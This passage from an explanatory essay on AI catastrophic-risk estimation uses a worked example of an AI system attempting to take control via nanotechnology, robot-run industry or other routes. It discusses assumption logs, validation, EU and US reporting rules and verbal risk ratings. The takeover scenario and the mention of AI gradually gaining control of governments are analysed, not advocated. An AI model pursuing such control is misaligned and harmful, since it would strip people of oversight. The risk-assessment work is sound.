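| Alternatives tried | Nanotechnology necessary, 1.6%. Complete overlap between routes, 3.0%. Nanotechnology irrelevant, 5.0%. Independent routes, 6.2%. No overlap, 7.0% |
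| Unlisted routes | If nanotechnology isn't necessary and all three routes would fail, a 10% chance that something else works. This raises 5.1% to 6.1% |
| Reasons to revise | Someone builds a machine that meets the definition of nanotechnology; a chip factory runs for months without workers; an investigation finds an attempt |
| Version | 1.1, 7 October 2026. Added the allowance for unlisted routes. Version 1.0 gave 5.1% only |

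A reader who is sure that nanotechnology is necessary can now replace the 25% with 100% and get 1.6%. Another who thinks a competent government would obstruct all three routes at once can dispute the "dependence" entry. The colleague who considers nanotechnology irrelevant can see that he and the analyst agree on the total by coincidence.

A reader who sees only "about 6%" can't tell how much the case for a policy worth adopting only if the risk is above 5% depends on the allowance for unlisted routes. Without the allowance, the analyst should drop the policy if her credence that nanotechnology is necessary exceeds 27%, and her credence is already 25%. With the allowance, the threshold is 43%. Her support for the policy is therefore much more secure if she believes in the allowance, but the 10% behind it is the least supported number in the report.

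Writing the definitions also shows where the example's original wording, "tries to take control", was unclear. An AI system might slowly gain control of governments because officials find it useful, without ever acting on a plan, and the original wording didn't settle whether this counted. The definition of an attempt excludes this case, so the report has to list it among those the estimate doesn't cover.

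### How AI risk assessors record their work

The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues, published in September 2026, proposes a log that records the assumption behind each parameter, the evidence for it and how confident the modellers are. Whoever maintains the model can then look up which assumptions a new development affects. Participants did not agree on how often to update a model, but they generally thought that updates should respond to new evidence and not only follow a schedule. Triggers could include the release of a much more capable AI system, a new kind of attack, or the failure of a central assumption.

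Keeping such a log is easier than showing that a model is right. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods, but no such record exists for AI catastrophe, and waiting for one would defeat the model's purpose. Jackson and colleagues suggest two partial checks. Modellers can test whether the ranking of the most important variables stays the same when different experts supply the inputs. A stable ranking makes the model more coherent, though not necessarily more accurate. Modellers can also test single components. For example, researchers have run trials that measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, and modellers can compare the results with the value a cyberattack model uses for that effect.

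A report could usefully mark which of its variables anyone could test. In the three-route example, engineers could measure how long existing factories run without workers, which would help in assessing the 12% figure for robot-run industry. It is hard to think of a similar test for whether nanotechnology is necessary.

Jackson and colleagues note that two models can produce very different estimates of damage and still rank the same three interventions in the same order. For someone choosing between interventions, the shared ranking may matter more than the damage estimates, so a report should include both.

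*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a more complete procedure, adapted from the methods of the nuclear and aerospace industries. Assessors trace each pathway from a feature of an AI system to a harm in society. For each pathway, they record the main steps, the assumptions and their justifications, the quality of the evidence, known biases, and how much the result depends on the critical assumptions. A code on the finished assessment shows how deep it went and whether one person or a team did it. The procedure comes as a spreadsheet, which was an early test version when the paper described it.

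Some researchers use coarse bands for likelihood and severity, generally an order of magnitude wide, because they think exact probabilities for unprecedented events would be falsely precise. They also avoid relying on a single score for a whole AI system, since it would hide which kinds of harm the system might cause and how the risks interact.

Their method shows why an estimate needs a label. When team members disagree, they examine one another's reasoning and select the highest reasonable estimates to avoid underestimating the risk. This is sensible for deciding whether a system is safe enough to release, but the result should not be compared with a best guess such as Carlsmith's 5%. In the three-route example, the analyst's best guess is 5.1%. The same beliefs give 28% if the analyst takes the top of the range for the attempt, for the availability of nanotechnology and for the other two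 routes, and assumes that any route is enough.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places extra obligations on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models. A Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. The code is voluntary (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025), but the Commission and the EU's AI Board have confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part that covers catastrophic risk. The experts who led its drafting assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

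Much of what the chapter requires resembles the report above. Before releasing a model in the EU, a developer that has signed the Code must give the EU's AI Office a report that includes:

- the estimated probability and severity of harm for each "systemic risk", the Code's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models
- assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model
- a justification for considering the risks acceptable, with the safety margin
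- foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold

The developer must update the report if one of those conditions is met. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why.

The Code also requires developers to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must state their assumptions. Few published estimates of existential risk are this explicit about timing.

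The Code's requirements are looser on the calculation itself. Developers may express an estimate as a probability distribution or as a word such as "moderate". The safety margin must allow for errors in the assessment, but otherwise need only be "appropriate". The measures on reporting don't explicitly require results under alternative structures or the assumed dependence between variables. Developers must use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what those are. The full report goes to the AI Office and the public gets a summary where necessary, so outside researchers may be unable to check the reasoning.

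Even so, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter a minimum standard that goes far beyond what the industry was doing.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and publish how they handle "catastrophic risk". The threshold for such a risk is an event with more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion in damage. Jackson and colleagues also discuss New York's RAISE Act, under which large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer might draw on both the EU chapter and SB 53 in one document. It includes sections on what the developer's model reports contain and when the developer updates them.

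None of these rules will produce an estimate of existential risk from AI. They apply to one developer or one model at a time, and an event that kills 60 people is far from an existential catastrophe. Low risks from individual models can also add up to a high total risk when many developers release models.

### Ratings in words

Developers often describe risk in words. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released with the model in September 2026, rates the risk from misalignment as "low". Readers can't turn that word into a probability, because one person might use "low" for anything under 10% and another for anything under 0.1%. The word can also hide changes in risk. If a developer estimated the risk at 0.2% for one model and 2% for the next, it might call both "low", and readers wouldn't see the tenfold increase.

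Touzet and colleagues note that numerical estimates are not always feasible, and that many organizations use descriptive categories instead. But a developer with no good basis for choosing between 0.1% and 1% could report that range rather than "low". The range is just as honest, and others could use it in a calculation.

Defining each word by a range, as the IPCC does, solves part of the problem. The UK's National Risk Register similarly plots threats, from pandemics to cyberattacks, on a grid of likelihood and impact. But such grids are coarse. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* points out that if each band is ten times the one before, the risk can vary by a factor of 100 within one cell. For instance, a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 10% chance of 10,000 deaths could share a cell, although the first means 10 expected deaths and the second 1,000.

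Ordinary words can also mislead readers who know how they are defined. On the IPCC's scale, a 5% chance of human extinction is "very unlikely", which sounds like a reason not to worry, yet few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. For outcomes this severe, the number should appear beside the word.

Developers also publish scores from tests of what a model can do, but Touzet and colleagues argue that these scores are only inputs to a risk estimate. A test might show that a model can plan a cyberattack, but the risk depends on who would use the model, which targets they would attack, and how well those targets are defended.

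### Whether the detail gives false precision

One objection to this is that a long table of percentages makes guesswork look like measurement. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were sceptical of very detailed models because they thought that, where data are poor, extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy and make the result depend heavily on poorly supported assumptions. In the three-route example, the estimate of 5.1% has two significant figures, but one doubtful input can move it anywhere from 1.3% to 12.7%.

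Reporting an estimate only as a band leaves out information that readers need. In the example, the alternative structures give estimates from 1.6% to 7.0%, which all fall between 1% and 10%. An analyst who reported only that band would hide the dispute over whether nanotechnology is necessary. Readers also couldn't tell whether the risk exceeds 5%, the level above which the policy is worth adopting.

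It is better to calculate with specific input values than with bands, because bands widen quickly when multiplied. Three inputs that each lie between 10% and 100% have a product anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. An estimate should vary the specific values to see which ones matter, and round only the result.

The reply to this objection is that an estimate is just as much a guess when its assumptions are left out, and other people can't find its mistakes. Because the methods were public, titotal could find errors in the *AI 2027* model and commenters could challenge Froolow's 1.6%. The bowtie preprint's narrow range is a clear case of false precision, but readers can see that only because the preprint also lists its inputs and how it combines them.

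These cases also show the limits of openness. Checking a model takes skill and many hours, and most published estimates will never get that much attention. A detailed report that nobody has examined may persuade people because it looks thorough. Independent reviewers would help, and Jackson and colleagues add that no organization should both help a developer build its risk model and audit that model. They discuss a body like the IPCC that would combine models from several groups. But they warn that governments have pressed the IPCC towards cautious conclusions and that AI companies would have similar motives.

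On balance, the objection is a good reason to keep the headline rough, but not to withhold the details behind it. In the example, the headline could be "About 5%, or 2% to 7% depending on how the routes combine, with very low confidence." Readers who want the details can find them in the tables.

Another reason to keep some details from the public is that a realistic account of how to attack a power grid or release a pathogen could help someone do it. The workshop's participants favoured several levels of disclosure, with general findings open to everyone and sensitive scenarios or values reserved for trusted technical bodies. They thought a model's structure would often be more useful to others than its exact values, and less sensitive. For example, an analyst can say whether she treats nanotechnology as necessary, as one route or as irrelevant without explaining how to build it.
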